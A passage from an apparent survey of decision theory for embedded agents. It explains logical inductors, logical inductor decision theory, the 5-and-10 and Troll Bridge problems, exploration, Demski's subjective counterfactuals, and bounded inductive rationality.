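Logical induction relaxes the Dutch book standard instead. An algorithm revises its probabilities day by day, where a "day" is just a step of the calculation. The test is whether a bettor with limited computing power could make unlimited money from the whole sequence. The definition has these parts:

- The **deductive process** is a program that keeps a growing list of proved sentences. By day n, for example, the list might hold everything that PA can prove in at most n characters.
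- The **market** gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1 each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.75 stands for a probability of 75%.
- A **trader** is a program that issues orders to buy and sell shares each day. Its orders can depend on that day's prices and all earlier ones, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price cannot make an order jump.

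A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Until the deductive process settles a sentence, nobody can say what a share in it is worth. The definition therefore values a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences, and it is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on that day's list true. Some plausible worlds contain contradictions that the process has yet to expose. In a world W, where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, the trader's worth is:

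```
worth on day n in W  =  the sum, over all sentences φ and days i up to n, of
                        (shares of φ bought on day i) × (W(φ) − price of φ on day i)
```

A sale counts as buying a negative number of shares. A trader exploits the market if the net value of its cash and shares, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

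Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader's worth is lowest on day 9, when it is −$4.50 in a world where the sentence is false. From day 10 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader gains $0.50 a day. The trader exploits the market because its worth grows without limit but never falls below −$4.50.

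A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ, and shares in φ and ψ are priced at $0.20 and $0.30. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of proved sentences, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The trader only needs to know that the two prices add up to less than $1.

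The lower limit excludes traders that double their stake after every loss, since they must risk unlimited losses to make unlimited gains. A logical inductor may still lose a limited amount to an efficient trader, and an unlimited amount to a trader too slow to count as efficient. Eells's bookie, who knows one fact that the agent lacks, can therefore win some money from the agent, but only a limited amount if the bookie is efficient.

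### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by giving an algorithm that computes one. The algorithm simulates the traders, so the market has no real buyers or sellers.

The algorithm begins by pairing every program with every permitted time limit, which gives a list that includes every efficient trader. If a program fails to produce valid orders within its limit, it makes no trade that day. On day n, the algorithm considers only the first n traders on the list.

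For each trader and each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the algorithm then scales down the trader's orders so that it cannot lose more than $b in any plausible world. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds them all up to form one combined trader, which can never lose more than $2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.

The last step is to find prices at which the combined trader cannot profit, given that its orders depend on those prices. One adjustment rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping the price between $0 and $1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. For example, if the trader buys 1 − 2p shares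 of a sentence at price p, the unchanged price is $0.50, where it buys none. If it buys one share whatever the price, the unchanged price is $1, where a purchase cannot make a profit.

The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches for fractions close enough that the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Its total gains are then less than $1, so it does not exploit the market. This means that no efficient trader does either.

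The deductive process affects the prices only through the budgets. A trader that has bought shares in an unproved sentence cannot bet that money elsewhere, since the sentence is false in some plausible worlds. A proof of the sentence rules out those worlds, and the trader can then place larger orders. A trader that keeps betting against theorems uses up its budget. Traders that anticipated earlier proofs therefore gain more influence over later prices.

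### The parity of pi's digits

The first n digits of pi take little time to compute, so a trader could work out the nth digit by day n, and the market would have to price it correctly. To get digits that traders can't compute in time, Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a tower of seven 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), minus 3.

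Let φ_n be the sentence "the nth of these digits is even". Assume that no efficient rule, even one that looks at the market's prices, can pick out a subset of these digits in which the proportion of even ones differs from one half in the long run. Then the price of φ_n on day n approaches $0.50. If this price kept falling to $0.45, a trader could buy each time it did, never holding more than about one unsettled share at a time. Half of the trader's shares would eventually pay $1, so its average profit would be about $0.05 a share and its total profit would grow without limit. The same argument with selling rules out prices that stay too high. The price of each φ_n still ends at 0 or 1 once the deductive process reaches the digit.

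This gives the agent probabilities that proof search could not. They arise because no efficient trader can exploit the market's prices, so no one has to specify in advance that digits behave like coin flips. If 60% of the digits at these positions were even, with no further pattern, the price would approach $0.60 instead.

A market can price unproved sentences well and still look badly wrong for a long time. Suppose a sequence of sentences comes in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and all the sentences in a block state that the same distant digit is even. A price of $0.50 is right for each sentence. But if a block of a million turns out to be true, the market has given 50% to a million true sentences in a row. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks to zero if the proportion of true sentences converges, or if a fast enough program can check earlier sentences in a sequence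 before the market has to price the next.

### Properties that matter for choice

The market's price for every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between $0.40 and $0.60, a trader could buy low, sell high and make $0.20 each time. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and refutable sentences at 0. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute end up strictly in between. One of these is the sentence that PA is consistent, even though the market comes to give a probability near 1 to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction up to any computable length. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who sees every instance of a general claim should become certain of the claim. No computable method can do this and also have coherent limiting probabilities.

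If an efficient program lists theorems one after another, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. This property matters more than coherence in the limit, which would be little use to an agent that has to act today. Where FairBot would need a proof that an unfamiliar opponent cooperates, Levine suggests using the probability an inductor assigns to that statement. If the opponent cooperates in every round, the probability assigned on day n to its cooperation in round n also approaches 1, even if working out its move would take far longer.

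The market also learns how sentences are related. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can verify this only one input at a time. As n grows, the probabilities the market gives to the three possible outputs on the nth input will approach a sum of 1, even while the market cannot determine which output is correct. Likewise, if two programs always make the same move, the market comes to give the two moves nearly equal probabilities before it can compute either.

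**Beliefs about its own prices.** Sentences of arithmetic can describe the market's algorithm, so the market also prices claims about its own prices, and its prices for these claims become accurate. Contrary, the program that runs a predictor on itself and does the opposite, does not prevent this. Suppose that on day n it shows heads exactly when the market prices "Contrary shows heads" below $0.50. A definite forecast either way would be wrong. The market's price approaches $0.50, so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be below $0.50. This works because each trader's trades must vary continuously with the price. If a trader could buy at any price below $0.50 and sell at any other, there would be no price at which it stopped trading.

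**Trust in later prices.** An inductor's current price for a sentence comes to match the price it expects to give later. If it expected tomorrow's calculations to raise a probability on average, it would already have raised it. Conditional on its later probability for a sentence being above 95%, its current probability for that sentence is at least about 95%, even if the sentence now looks unlikely. The theorem requires a slightly blurred threshold because of sentences like Contrary's. If a sentence states that its own later price will be below $0.50, a later price of exactly $0.50 makes it false, so the inductor should not defer to that price.

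The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Early prices can be so inconsistent that this ratio exceeds 1 (for example, 0.12 divided by 0.01 is 12), so the definition caps it at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms with ψ added.

That theorem gives no useful guarantee if the axioms refute ψ. Once the refutation is on the list, no world is plausible, so no trader's worth can grow without limit and any prices satisfy the criterion. This matters for an agent that asks what would happen if it took an action it will not take, because PA can simulate the agent's program and so refute the statement that the agent takes that action.

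### What the criterion leaves open

All of these guarantees concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a market would still be a logical inductor if every price were set to 0 on day 23, because any finite number of bad days gives a trader only a limited profit. A market can therefore satisfy the criterion even if its prices are worthless for the first billion days.

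No program can calculate how long to wait for any given theorem's price to come within a given margin of 1 and stay there. If one could, a computer could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of PA, which is impossible. The computer would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that falls outside a margin after the day calculated for that margin. One search would always succeed, because a theorem has a proof and a sentence that is not a theorem has a limiting price below 1.

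The algorithm prices very long sentences poorly, even when they are easy to judge. On any day, it gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences, all of which its simulated traders are trading, and it gives every other sentence a price of 0. "1 + 1 + ... + 1 is even", with a trillion 1s, is plainly true to anyone who knows the count, but on an early day the algorithm may give both the sentence and its negation a price of 0. The guarantees for day n cover only sentences that a program can write down in time polynomial in n.

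The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds each day's prices by trying possible price lists one after another. For each list, it checks the combined trader's gains under every assignment of true and false to the sentences being traded, and just 100 sentences have about 10^30 assignments. It cannot limit its computation to the one sentence a decision depends on. Garrabrant and colleagues offer it as a theoretical ideal, comparable to Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable method for predicting observations, and hope that some of its ideas can be used in practical methods.

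An updateless agent faces a further difficulty, which a faster computer would not remove. A Bayesian's present beliefs are its prior conditioned on what it has observed, so it can set the observations aside and return to the prior. A logical inductor instead sets each day's prices to defeat that day's combined trader, and these prices need not equal the previous day's prices conditioned on the newly proved sentences. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, call the updating mechanism "not very transparent" and leave open whether a more principled account exists. Bayesian versions of logical induction are one attempt to provide such an account. Without one, an updateless agent could treat the prices of some early day as its prior, but the logical induction criterion does not guarantee that any particular early day's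 prices are sensible.

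## Conditioning on one's own action with a logical inductor

A logical inductor prices statements about the agent's own program along with every other mathematical statement. An agent can therefore look up how well it is likely to do if it takes each action, and take the action with the highest figure. This is logical inductor decision theory (LIDT). If A_n is the agent's action on day n and U_n is its payoff, the rule is:

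```
choose the a that maximises  E_n[ U_n | A_n = a ]
```

Here E_n is an expectation under the conditional prices of day n. An agent choosing between a safe $1 and a $100 bet on the parity of a distant digit of pi now takes the bet, whereas proof-based UDT could not assign a value to it.

The rule is a version of evidential decision theory, since the agent conditions on its own action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) bases a theory of learning agents on the same idea. It contrasts these agents with causal ones, which update their beliefs about the world on what they perceive but not on what they do. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that people usually assume, without proof, that an agent will fail if it predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its perceptions.

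LIDT uses everything the agent believes on the day it acts, so it is not updateless. UDT 1.0 uses earlier beliefs but also conditions on the agent's action, so any flaw in a logical inductor's conditional expectations also affects an updateless agent that relies on them.

### Bets on actions the agent never takes

Traders move conditional prices by making conditional bets. To bet on φ given ψ at a price of q, a trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells q shares of ψ. If q is the current conditional price, the sale exactly pays for the purchase. If ψ turns out true, the trader gains 1 − q when φ is true and loses q when it is false. If ψ turns out false, all the shares are worthless and the bet is void, so the trader neither gains nor loses.

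In 2017 Scott Garrabrant used void bets to construct a logical inductor that fails the 5-and-10 problem, in which the agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. One trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day it bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much, so the agent compares $5 with about $0 and takes the $5.

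The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, and its wrong bets about the $10 are void because the agent did not take the $10. The trader has therefore lost nothing and can make the same bets the next day, provided the market has learned the agent's action and payoff by then. Traders that predict the $10 payoff correctly cannot profit by betting against it, because their bets are void too. So the market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and the agent takes the $5 forever.

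This is the inductive counterpart of a spurious proof, since the agent again never takes the action that would correct its mistake. The misleading trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, so raising the market price of "the agent takes the $10" would not help. One commenter suggested doing this by adding wealthy traders who keep that price above some minimum before each decision.

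In this problem, PA can easily prove that taking the $10 leads to $10, and *Passing Troll Bridge* points out that such a proof can defeat the rich trader under the standard algorithm for a logical inductor. The algorithm's budgets limit a trader's losses only in plausible worlds, so they don't limit purchases of a sentence that the deductive process has already proved. A small trader can wait for the proof that the $10 bill pays $10, then buy the largest number of shares it can write down and overwhelm the rich trader.

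The agent's choice between the $5 and the $10 may therefore depend on the order in which proofs arrive. The void bets remain a problem when the agent must act before anyone can prove what its actions lead to, which is when it most needs a logical inductor.

### What exploration repairs

The obvious remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking an action that does not look best, in order to learn what it leads to. The agent can do this without a source of random numbers by consulting the market's prices for its own actions:

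```
if the price of "A_n = 5"  is below ε:   take the $5
if the price of "A_n = 10" is below ε:   take the $10
otherwise:                               take the action with the higher E_n
```

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent currently prefers the $5. The price of "the agent takes the $10" then settles near $0.01, just as the price of "Contrary shows heads" settles near $0.50. It settles so close to $0.01 that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below, and the agent takes the $10 on about one day in a hundred.

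On those days the rich trader's bets count, and they lose. The trader eventually runs out of money, the conditional prices come to reflect the real payoffs, and the agent takes the $10 on all but about 1% of days. The rule extends the chicken rule from actions the agent can rule out to actions it merely considers very unlikely.

Exploration is dangerous because an agent that tries every available action will eventually try a disastrous one if there is one, such as pressing a button that destroys the world.

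### What exploration spoils

Even when every action is safe to try, an action taken as exploration can have different consequences from the same action taken by choice. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against an opponent with about the same computing power, which tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. At first both cooperate and earn 2 each. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent does not predict this and cooperates, so the agent earns 3. The agent concludes that defecting earns more and starts to defect by choice. The opponent learns to expect this and defects as well, so both now earn 1. When the agent explores by cooperating, the opponent again fails to predict it and defects. The agent earns 0, so it continues to believe that defecting is better.

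Garrabrant gives a version in which the predictor has exactly the agent's own beliefs. The agent again chooses between $5 and $10, but also gets $100 multiplied by the market's price for "the agent takes the $5". With ε at 0.01, its payoffs are:

| What the agent usually takes | Market's price for "takes the $5" | Payoff on a usual day | Payoff when it explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
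| $10 | 0.01 | $11 | $6 |

An agent that usually takes the $5 gets a $99 bonus, but whenever it explores, it finds that the $10 pays $5 more. The bonus is the same whichever bill it takes that day, because the market can't predict which days are exploration days. The agent therefore learns to take the $10, which shrinks its bonus to $1 and leaves it with $11 a day. After that, exploring only shows it that taking the $5 pays less. The agent is right about single days, but it never observes what would happen if it usually took the $5.

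This difficulty disappears if the predictor is strong enough to foresee when the agent will explore. It then pays the full bonus on days when the agent explores by taking the $5, so the agent learns to take the $5. LIDT with exploration can therefore do well against predictors much stronger than the agent but badly against those that are only as strong.

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study agents that estimate the value of each action from past rewards and act on the estimates. They prove that these agents can only settle on ratifiable policies, meaning policies under which every action the agent takes is the best one, given that it has that policy. Taking the $5 is not ratifiable in this problem, because an agent that everyone expects to take the $5 gets more by taking the $10.

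### Troll Bridge

Both failures so far come from missing or misleading experience. In Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem, an agent can fail even after a long run of good experience, because of something it proves. The agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. What counts as a bad reason depends on the kind of agent.

For a proof-based agent, it is an inconsistency in the agent's own logic. The payoffs are:

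```
the agent crosses and PA is consistent:      10
the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent:   −10
the agent stays where it is:                  0
```

The agent looks first for a proof that crossing leads to 10, then for a proof that staying leads to 10, then for proofs that crossing or staying leads to 0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof, and stays if it finds none. Let L be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

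1. Suppose that PA proves L, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing leads to 10 or to 0. Either conflicts with L, so PA also proves that the agent does not cross.
3. By explosion, PA then proves that crossing leads to 10. This is the first proof the agent looks for, so the agent crosses, and PA can verify that it does.
4. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it does not. So PA is inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
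5. So if PA proves L, then L is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves L. The agent can also prove that staying leads to 0, so it stays. Yet PA is consistent, and crossing would have been safe.

Staying may be reasonable for this agent, since it acts only on proofs, the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. But the agent is strangely certain that if it crossed, the troll would destroy the bridge, when one would expect it to be unsure. It reasons as though crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent.

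Troll Bridge grew out of the universe described earlier in which an action's payoff depends on PA's consistency. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat argues that the argument goes wrong by running backwards along the causal order. The agent's proof search causes its action, but the argument starts from the action and infers what the search must have found. Pearl's method forbids this step because an intervention cuts the arrows into the action. Eisenstat concludes that logic has no good equivalent of this cut yet.

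Choosing the shorter of two conflicting proofs does not help either. If the agent searches only proofs up to some length, PA can eventually prove, by running the agent, that it does not cross. By explosion, PA then proves that crossing leads to 10 as well as to −10. But the misleading proof of −10 is short, while the proof of 10 must be longer than the agent's limit, since the agent would otherwise have found it and crossed.

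### An agent that weighs risks

An agent that uses probabilities should be able to accept a small risk that its logic is inconsistent. If it put that risk at 1% and nothing else could go wrong, crossing would have an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, compared with 0 for staying.

Suppose that the agent assigns probability 0 to anything it can refute and 1 to anything it can prove. It follows a chicken rule, so it immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if they are equal. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. With L as before, the agent can reason as follows:

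1. Suppose that it has a proof of L, and that it crosses.
2. It crossed either because crossing had the higher expectation or because of the chicken rule.
3. Given the proof of L, the expectation for crossing was −10, which is lower than 0. So it crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and L is true.

By Löb's theorem the agent proves L and stays. It is then certain that crossing would lead to the bad outcome, so it never weighs the risk. It would stay even if the loss were a millionth of a unit instead of 10, because its expectation for crossing would still be below 0. Making the agent cross when the expectations are equal doesn't change the result if the troll punishes that as well.

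The chicken rule protects agents from spurious proofs but exposes them to Troll Bridge.

### The version for logical inductors

For an agent that explores, the troll destroys the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as exploration. One might expect a logical inductor to cope with this, since it can learn from earlier days that crossing by choice is safe. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* sketches an argument that it cannot. The argument concerns what happens on day n, for every n large enough that the prices respond properly to proofs:

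1. Suppose that by day n the deductive process has proved "if the agent crosses on day n, the troll destroys the bridge", and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crossed either by exploring or because E_n was higher for crossing.
3. The market's prices take account of the proof, so E_n was lower for crossing. The agent was therefore exploring.
4. So the troll destroys the bridge, as the sentence in step 1 states.

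Löb's theorem then yields a proof of that sentence. The agent might start with market prices that favour crossing, cross safely for thousands of days, and get 10 each time. Once the prices reflect the proof, the agent stops crossing, except when it explores. On those days the troll destroys the bridge, which seems to confirm that the agent was right to stop.

A reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning can also fail to cross, but whether it does depends on its initial expectations. If it starts out expecting the bridge to collapse, it crosses only to explore, and the troll then destroys the bridge, which confirms the expectation. If it starts out expecting the bridge to hold, it crosses by choice and keeps crossing. The troll could instead punish any crossing that past successes do not justify, but then no agent could ever cross safely, and a failure to cross would not be evidence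 about how the agent reasons. Troll Bridge is more troubling because its agent refuses to cross whatever it believed at first, although it seems that it could cross safely.

### Loosening the tie between prices and proofs

Step 3 requires market prices to reflect a proof as soon as it appears. The definition of a logical inductor doesn't guarantee this, because the criterion only restricts long-run behaviour. If a wealthy trader kept betting that crossing is safe, the agent might keep crossing after the proof appeared, in which case the proof could not have been valid.

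*Passing Troll Bridge* finds that this probably fails if the inductor's prices jump to 1 whenever the deductive process proves a sentence. It also appears to fail for the standard algorithm, because a small trader can again buy enough shares in a proved sentence to outweigh the wealthy one. This helps the agent in the 5-and-10 problem, where the proof is a good guide, but stops it from crossing the bridge here.

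The post caps the number of shares a trader can exchange in a day, according to how much the trader can afford to lose. The agent gets 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying and 0 if the troll destroys the bridge. A trader called the enforcer starts with a large fortune and bets on safe crossings. This keeps the expected value of crossing above 0.505, so the agent chooses to cross nearly every day. To push the value lower, the other traders would have to sell the enforcer shares in a safe crossing at about 51 cents each, and nearly all of those shares pay $1. The other traders lose money on average and are unlikely ever to match the enforcer's fortune, so the agent keeps crossing.

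This result needs the deductive process to report safe and unsafe crossings without favouring the unsafe ones. It also relies on a conjecture that a gambler playing at unfavourable odds will probably never catch up with a much richer opponent. The modified market is no longer a logical inductor, because an efficient trader can exploit it by making rapidly growing bets on sentences whose truth is already settled. It still has all the desirable properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors, since the traders in their proofs make only modest bets. The post calls the construction "horribly hacky" and predicts that a proper solution will not need exploration.

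Demski objects in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that the theory of belief gives no reason for this looseness. Every other consideration favours tighter prices, because traders can profit from a market whose prices lag behind its proofs. Closing the gap would improve the market but make the agent stop crossing. The construction shows that the argument against crossing can be escaped, but the agent's success depends on a defect in its beliefs.

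### Accepting the refusal to cross

Another response is that the agent is right to stay. A commenter argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which requires proving its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge would collapse.

This inference is sound for an observer, who should expect an explosion on seeing a proof-based agent step onto the bridge. But the agent is deciding whether to cross, so it needs to know what crossing would cause.

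A chess player could make a similar mistake. She sees a queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only poor players sacrifice their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, so she rejects the sacrifice. Her mistake is to count the sacrifice as evidence of poor play before she has worked out whether it is a poor move. She could still reasonably doubt her skill after a series of blunders, or be wary of queen sacrifices in general.

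How far the comparison applies depends on the agent. A proof-based agent has a reason to avoid the bridge that does not involve this circular reasoning, because it cannot prove the bridge safe and never takes unproved risks. An agent that weighs probabilities has no such reason, since it could cross as a calculated risk. Only a proof stops it from crossing, and that proof depends on the agent being stopped by it. This agent's refusal is much harder to defend.

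### A bookmaker's argument for conditional probabilities

If conditioning on an action gives absurd answers, the agent could use counterfactual expectations that it does not compute from conditional probabilities, as causal and functional decision theory do. But an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations may lose money to a bookmaker.

Take Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box, and either $10 or nothing in the large one. Suppose a causal agent thinks it equally likely to take one box or both. It then expects $5 from taking one box and $6 from taking both. Conditional on its taking both, however, it expects only $1. The bookmaker proceeds in two stages:

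1. Before the decision, he offers a ticket for $1. If the agent takes both boxes, the ticket pays $6 minus whatever was in the boxes. If it takes one, the ticket is void. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the ticket will pay $6 − $1 = $5, so it values the ticket at $2.50 and buys it.
2. During the decision, he offers to buy the ticket back for $0.50. The agent now uses its causal expectations. If it takes both boxes, it expects them to contain $6, so the ticket is worth nothing. If it takes one box, the ticket is void. It sells in either case.

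The agent loses $0.50 whatever it does, and the bookmaker needed no information that the agent lacked. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a related argument. In one scenario, an agent using causal decision theory loses money on average from a single choice, and in another it is certain to lose money over two choices.

The argument assumes that the agent is unsure of its action and that buying the ticket does not change what it will do. An agent certain that it won't take both boxes would pay nothing for the ticket. The argument may also fail if the agent is unsure only because it explores. Such an agent sells the ticket when it acts as intended, but may still hold it when exploration makes it take both boxes, which is when the ticket pays. So the argument is a real challenge to causal agents that do not know what they will do, but it does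 not show that the two kinds of expectation must always agree.

### Demski's subjective theory of counterfactuals

Demski accepts both the bookmaker's argument and the lesson of Troll Bridge. He proposes that counterfactual expectations should match conditional ones in every situation the agent really encounters, but that the agent should not compute one from the other. The two can then differ inside a hypothetical argument.

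Suppose the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The Troll Bridge argument then supposes that the agent has a proof that crossing leads to −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. So if the agent crosses, it may have done so because crossing looked best, in which case the troll does nothing. The agent can no longer show that a proof that crossing leads to −10 would make crossing lead to −10, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Without a proof that crossing leads to −10, the conditional expectation also stays at 10. The two expectations therefore never actually differ, and the bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

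The troll could instead destroy the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that such a troll would punish everyone who does not reason like an evidential agent. Evidential agents do not cross, so nobody could cross safely, and refusing to cross would not be a mistake.

He models his rules of coherence for counterfactuals on the axioms of probability, which restrict how a person's beliefs fit together without settling what the person should believe about any particular matter. Write C(A|B) for "if B were the case, A would be". In the permissive version of the theory, the main rule is:

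```
if C(A|B) and B are both true, then A is true
```

An agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking the action. It has no chicken rule or forced exploration. It experiments when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by acting, so it can avoid pressing the button that destroys the world. However, it may never correct a false belief that an action is catastrophic.

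### Where the permissive version gets stuck

The permissive rules allow an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Demski considers a mistake. He had hoped that experience would correct it. Let p be the market's probability that the agent takes one box, and suppose traders hold one of two hypotheses about the $1 and $10 boxes:

| Hypothesis | Payoff for taking one box | Payoff for taking both |
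|---|---|---|
| Physical causality (the prediction stays fixed) | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| Logical causality (the prediction follows the choice) | 10 | 1 |

If the agent is almost sure to take both boxes, p is near 0 and both hypotheses predict a payoff of about $1 for doing so. The agent gets $1 and learns nothing. If p is one half, physical causality predicts $5 for one box and $6 for both, so the hypotheses disagree. If the agent then takes one box and gets $10, logical causality was right, and one would expect the traders who believe in physical causality to lose money.

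Traders who bet on physical causality may not lose money overall. The market also trades in what the agent would have got by taking both boxes, and these bets stay open. Once everyone knows that the agent took one box, p, the probability that it does so, is 1, so the payoff for taking both is $11 under physical causality. No observation will contradict that figure. If most of the market's money is bet on physical causality, the price stays near $11, and traders who bet on $1 have probably lost their stakes. The agent then concludes that it should have taken both boxes.

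Conditional bets would have avoided this. The bets on taking both boxes would be void, so the traders who believe in logical causality would get those stakes back. They would also keep their winnings on the $10. Refunds would protect the traders who are right in this case, even though refunds let the rich trader mislead the agent in the 5-and-10 problem.

Eisenstat once defended the permissive agent on the grounds that it might believe the predictor fills the large box only when the agent takes one box as an experiment, a belief that no experiment could refute. Demski answers that a learning rule should not let such a possibility permanently keep the agent from learning the lesson, and reports that Eisenstat came to accept the bookmaker's argument.

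### The version nobody has built

Demski therefore wants a restrictive version whose extra rules make counterfactual expectations approach conditional ones as the agent gains experience, without forcing a counterfactual to agree with a proof about the action. He has not found such rules.

One option is to add axioms to the permissive version. Another is to introduce a new kind of conditional bet. Traders would get their stake back if the condition is false, but the price would not have to respond to a proof that the condition implies a certain outcome. A market could then keep a high price on a safe crossing, as long as the bridge never collapsed when the agent crossed by choice. These bets would mean giving up the standard definition of conditional probability as a ratio, even where the ratio is well defined. They would probably also require the chicken rule again, since bets conditional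 on an action the agent never takes are always void.

In an earlier scheme, Benson-Tilsen trained a market directly on counterfactuals, but the guarantee covered only the prices for actions the agent actually took. Benson-Tilsen expected spurious counterfactuals to be a problem. Feedback on the other actions would have to come from outside the agent. Demski suggests that a human supervisor could sometimes correct counterfactual estimates that look badly wrong, though people are not good at putting numbers on counterfactuals.

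Even a successful restrictive version would not be updateless. The agent would use it to predict the outcome of each action given its present beliefs, so in counterfactual mugging an agent that already knows how the coin landed would still refuse to pay.

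## Learning the value of actions without logical counterfactuals

Demski's permissive market fails on bets about boxes the agent did not take, because no observation ever settles them. An agent could avoid such bets by recording only the rewards it received, or by assuming the worst about whatever it cannot predict. Either way, it would not have to work out what follows from a false statement about its own program.

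### Averages of past rewards

The simplest record is an average reward for each action. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep something like this, and so can settle only on ratifiable policies. Bell and colleagues proved this in 2021, assuming that the learner ends up almost always taking an action it rates highest, and that if its policy settles, its estimates become accurate for that policy. If the policy were not ratifiable, accurate estimates would be higher for some other action, and the learner would move away from the policy.

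In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner takes one box, and she puts 10 in the opaque box with that probability. Taking one box pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 5 more whatever the value of p. A learner that never stops exploring can therefore settle only on taking both, although it would earn 10 if it always took one box and only 5 if it always took both. As with logical inductor agents, the difficulty disappears if the predictor also foresees the exploratory choices.

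Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death knows the probabilities with which a traveller chooses between two cities, and picks his own city with the same probabilities. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always strongly favours one city, apart from rare exploration, cannot follow this policy, so it keeps switching its favourite. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which learners that mix their actions more smoothly fail to settle, although a ratifiable policy exists.

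A learner that kept averages for whole policies would avoid these traps. It would also pay in a repeated counterfactual mugging, because the policy of paying earns an average of $45 a round. A learner that rates actions separately in each situation refuses, because when the coin lands heads, paying only costs it $10. The drawback of rating policies, as in UDT 1.1, is that there are far too many to try.

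### Hypotheses that promise a reward

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), the agent instead keeps a record of rules for choosing. Each day it receives a finite list of options, picks one, and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The paper leaves the rewards of the other options undefined.

One of their reasons is a problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program picks A on this very problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice, and therefore what B is worth. B is worth 1 if the agent picks A and 0 if it picks B, so the option it rejects is always the better one. A learner that looks only at the rewards it has received has no difficulty here, because B has never paid anything to an agent that picked it.

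A hypothesis, in this theory, is a program that recommends an option each day and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also states an estimate of its own reward. It rejects a hypothesis on any day when the promise exceeds this estimate, and tests a hypothesis by taking the recommended option. Given a class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit, the agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two conditions:

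```
No overestimation:  for every ε > 0, the average of (estimate − reward)
                    over all days so far eventually stays below ε

Coverage:           for each hypothesis, either the agent rejects it on only
                    finitely many days, or its record, the sum of
                    (reward − promise) over its tests so far, falls without
                    limit along the days on which the agent rejects it
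```

Each condition is weak by itself. An agent could meet the first by always estimating 0, and the second by always estimating 1, since no hypothesis can promise more. Together they force the agent either to earn what the hypotheses promise or to find out that it can't. One test lowers a record by at most 1, so an agent that keeps rejecting a hypothesis has to test it infinitely often. That makes the theory unsuitable for a world with a button that destroys everything, because some hypothesis will promise a large reward for pressing it.

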